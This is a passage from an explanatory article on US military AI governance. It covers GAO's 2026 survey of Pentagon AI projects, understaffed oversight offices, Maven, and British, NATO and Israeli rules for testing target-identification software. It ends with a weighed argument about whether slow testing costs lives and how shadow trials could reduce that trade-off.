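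Its Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials did not expect to fill the rest while they restructured the office. The restructuring was meant to speed up AI, but it also became a reason to leave posts vacant for people who help others test it. Planning for the wider AI workforce is also hard because the department has yet to follow an earlier GAO recommendation to fully define and identify its AI staff.

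In January 2026 Hegseth's strategy memo called for an "AI-first" force. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes new development timelines and a requirement that AI models be free of usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Hegseth explained his reason in a speech at SpaceX that January, saying AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

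The memo also directs the department to measure what new AI does for the mission. This could improve evaluation by shifting attention from features and user counts to results, but that depends on the metrics. If a headquarters measures mission impact by strikes per day, it will reward volume again. Measuring launchers destroyed for each civilian vehicle struck would require it to establish what it hit.

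The March 2026 plan to secure Maven's funding by making it a program of record could likewise help or hurt. Such a program normally has a formal requirement, where officials could set a limit on misidentification, and its own budget line, which could pay for testing against that limit. But officials could instead write the requirement to match the existing software. By March 2026 forces were also using Maven in a war, and a bad test result would have been much harder to act on than before units depended on it.

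### GAO's survey of ten projects

For its October report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, Special Operations Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one use of AI. These uses included automatic target recognition.

Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations and four reported none, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The four could be more worrying than the six, because their teams may not have looked for risks. But their projects might also be harmless office tools or too new to judge.

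Four respondents said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo that cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that in four cases no requirement matched the tenets. Neither account shows that these systems identify targets badly, because a requirement could set a strict limit on misidentification without being aligned with the tenets. Following every tenet would not guarantee such a limit either.

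The answers on monitoring matter more for correct identification. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether it would happen. If nobody monitors a detector, its users may not learn that its error rate doubles in snow. The seven who expected monitoring may plan to track only faults and usage, because counting wrong identifications requires evidence of what each object was.

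The sample of ten is too small to describe the department, and the auditors caution against generalising from it. Officials had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. The respondents were also reporting on their own organisations. They answered between June and August 2025, so the survey largely predates Hegseth's memo and cannot be used to measure its effect, although GAO updated the case summaries to March 2026.

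The AI office's records are firmer evidence. Of the 64 lines of effort in the responsible-AI plan the department published in 2022, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. This count gives minor and major tasks equal weight. According to GAO, one of the first efforts completed was for each part of the department to name or hire someone to lead the work. That is easier than, for example, building test tools that everyone can use. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools in its classified environment, where many targeting systems run.

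A council that was supposed to help with such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had difficulties that they thought collaboration would have eased. Even after it resumed meeting, the council still lacked a charter setting out its duties and how often it should meet.

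GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but the report had been published only eight days earlier. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR (in a report carried by KJZZ) that the department had signalled it wanted the tenets but that they were "not a department instruction". A project manager who is short of time would probably risk less by ignoring them than by missing a deadline. At a hearing in 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, had complained that the department had plenty of people in charge but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In September 2026, three Democratic senators wrote that the push for AI might be outpacing its governance, Military Times reported.

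### Britain, NATO and Israel

Britain has made more of its policy binding. Its directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, applies to the Ministry of Defence's own teams throughout a system's life. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for its use, teams must assess ethical risks, and the most serious cases go to ministers. This answers Bacon's complaint better than an American memo does, because a named officer has to account for an omission.

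The British directive sets no general limit on misidentification, which would be impractical for rules that cover both payroll programs and target detectors. Each team must choose its own measures and pass marks. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires Britain to review the legality of new weapons. Such a review could examine how often software confuses civilian and military vehicles, but states disagree on whether a program that only advises people counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

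NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life, through NATO or national procedures, so the alliance depends heavily on its members' own tests. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System and announced that it had taken only six months from requirement to purchase. Allies who want to rely on the software would need to know whether the American tests covered their vehicles, terrain and data, since a detector that has rarely seen a Polish or Finnish lorry may mistake it for something else.

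Israel has published much less about how it tests such systems. Its stated rule requires analysts to verify each target but does not set an error rate. Yet the reported spot check of Lavender was essentially the kind of measurement that most public guidance elsewhere recommends only in general terms. The problem was that officers reportedly took the result as a reason to check less.

| | What the public rules do | What they leave open |
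|---|---|---|
| United States | Give detailed test advice; require senior review of autonomous weapons | Error limits for software that recommends targets |
| Britain | Bind defence teams and name responsible officers | Pass marks for each system |
| NATO | Set shared principles | Much of the testing, which falls to members |
| Israel | Require analysts to verify targets, according to the military | How testers measure errors, and the results |

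### Whether slow testing costs lives

Hegseth's argument about moving too slowly can also be made on humanitarian grounds. If new software identifies targets better than the people and programs it replaces, each month of testing keeps a worse process in use. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets a month and misidentifies 20 of them, and the new software would cut this to 10. During a six-month test, the force would make 60 wrong strikes that it could have avoided, and it might also lose soldiers to launchers that the old process missed.

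But before the test, nobody knows whether the software is better. If it would instead raise wrong strikes to 40 a month, six months of testing would prevent 120 of them. On these figures, immediate use reduces expected wrong strikes only if the chance that the software is better exceeds two in three. Supporters might reasonably put that chance higher for an update to a proven system than for a new product that has only passed its supplier's demonstration.

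The harm from immediate use also continues after the six months. Wrong strikes can look like successes in a force's records, as the Kabul strike did for 19 days, so the force might go on using the worse software without noticing. The harm from delay is also hard to see, because nobody records the launchers that an untested program would have found.

Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The Pentagon took a similar view in its 2022 plan, that testing would speed up adoption because troops would trust the tested systems. This is plausible for a detector that annoys its users with false alarms, but less certain for software that saves a headquarters time, since staff may adopt it eagerly even if no one has tested it.

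Much of the conflict disappears if testing and use overlap. A headquarters could run the new software on live data without showing its output to the people who choose targets. Investigators would then examine the cases where the software and the staff disagreed, plus a random sample where they agreed, because both can make the same mistake. At 1,000 targets a month, this trial would probably reveal a doubling of the error rate within a month or two. It would not measure how people behave once they see the software's advice, so in the next trial a few trained reviewers would have to use the software at a limited pace.

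In an emergency, a commander may decide that even a month is too long to wait for testing. The approval could then cover only the uses where a mistake does least harm, such as choosing which video an analyst watches next or looking for reasons to hold fire. It could also expire on a fixed date unless testers have measured the error rate by then.
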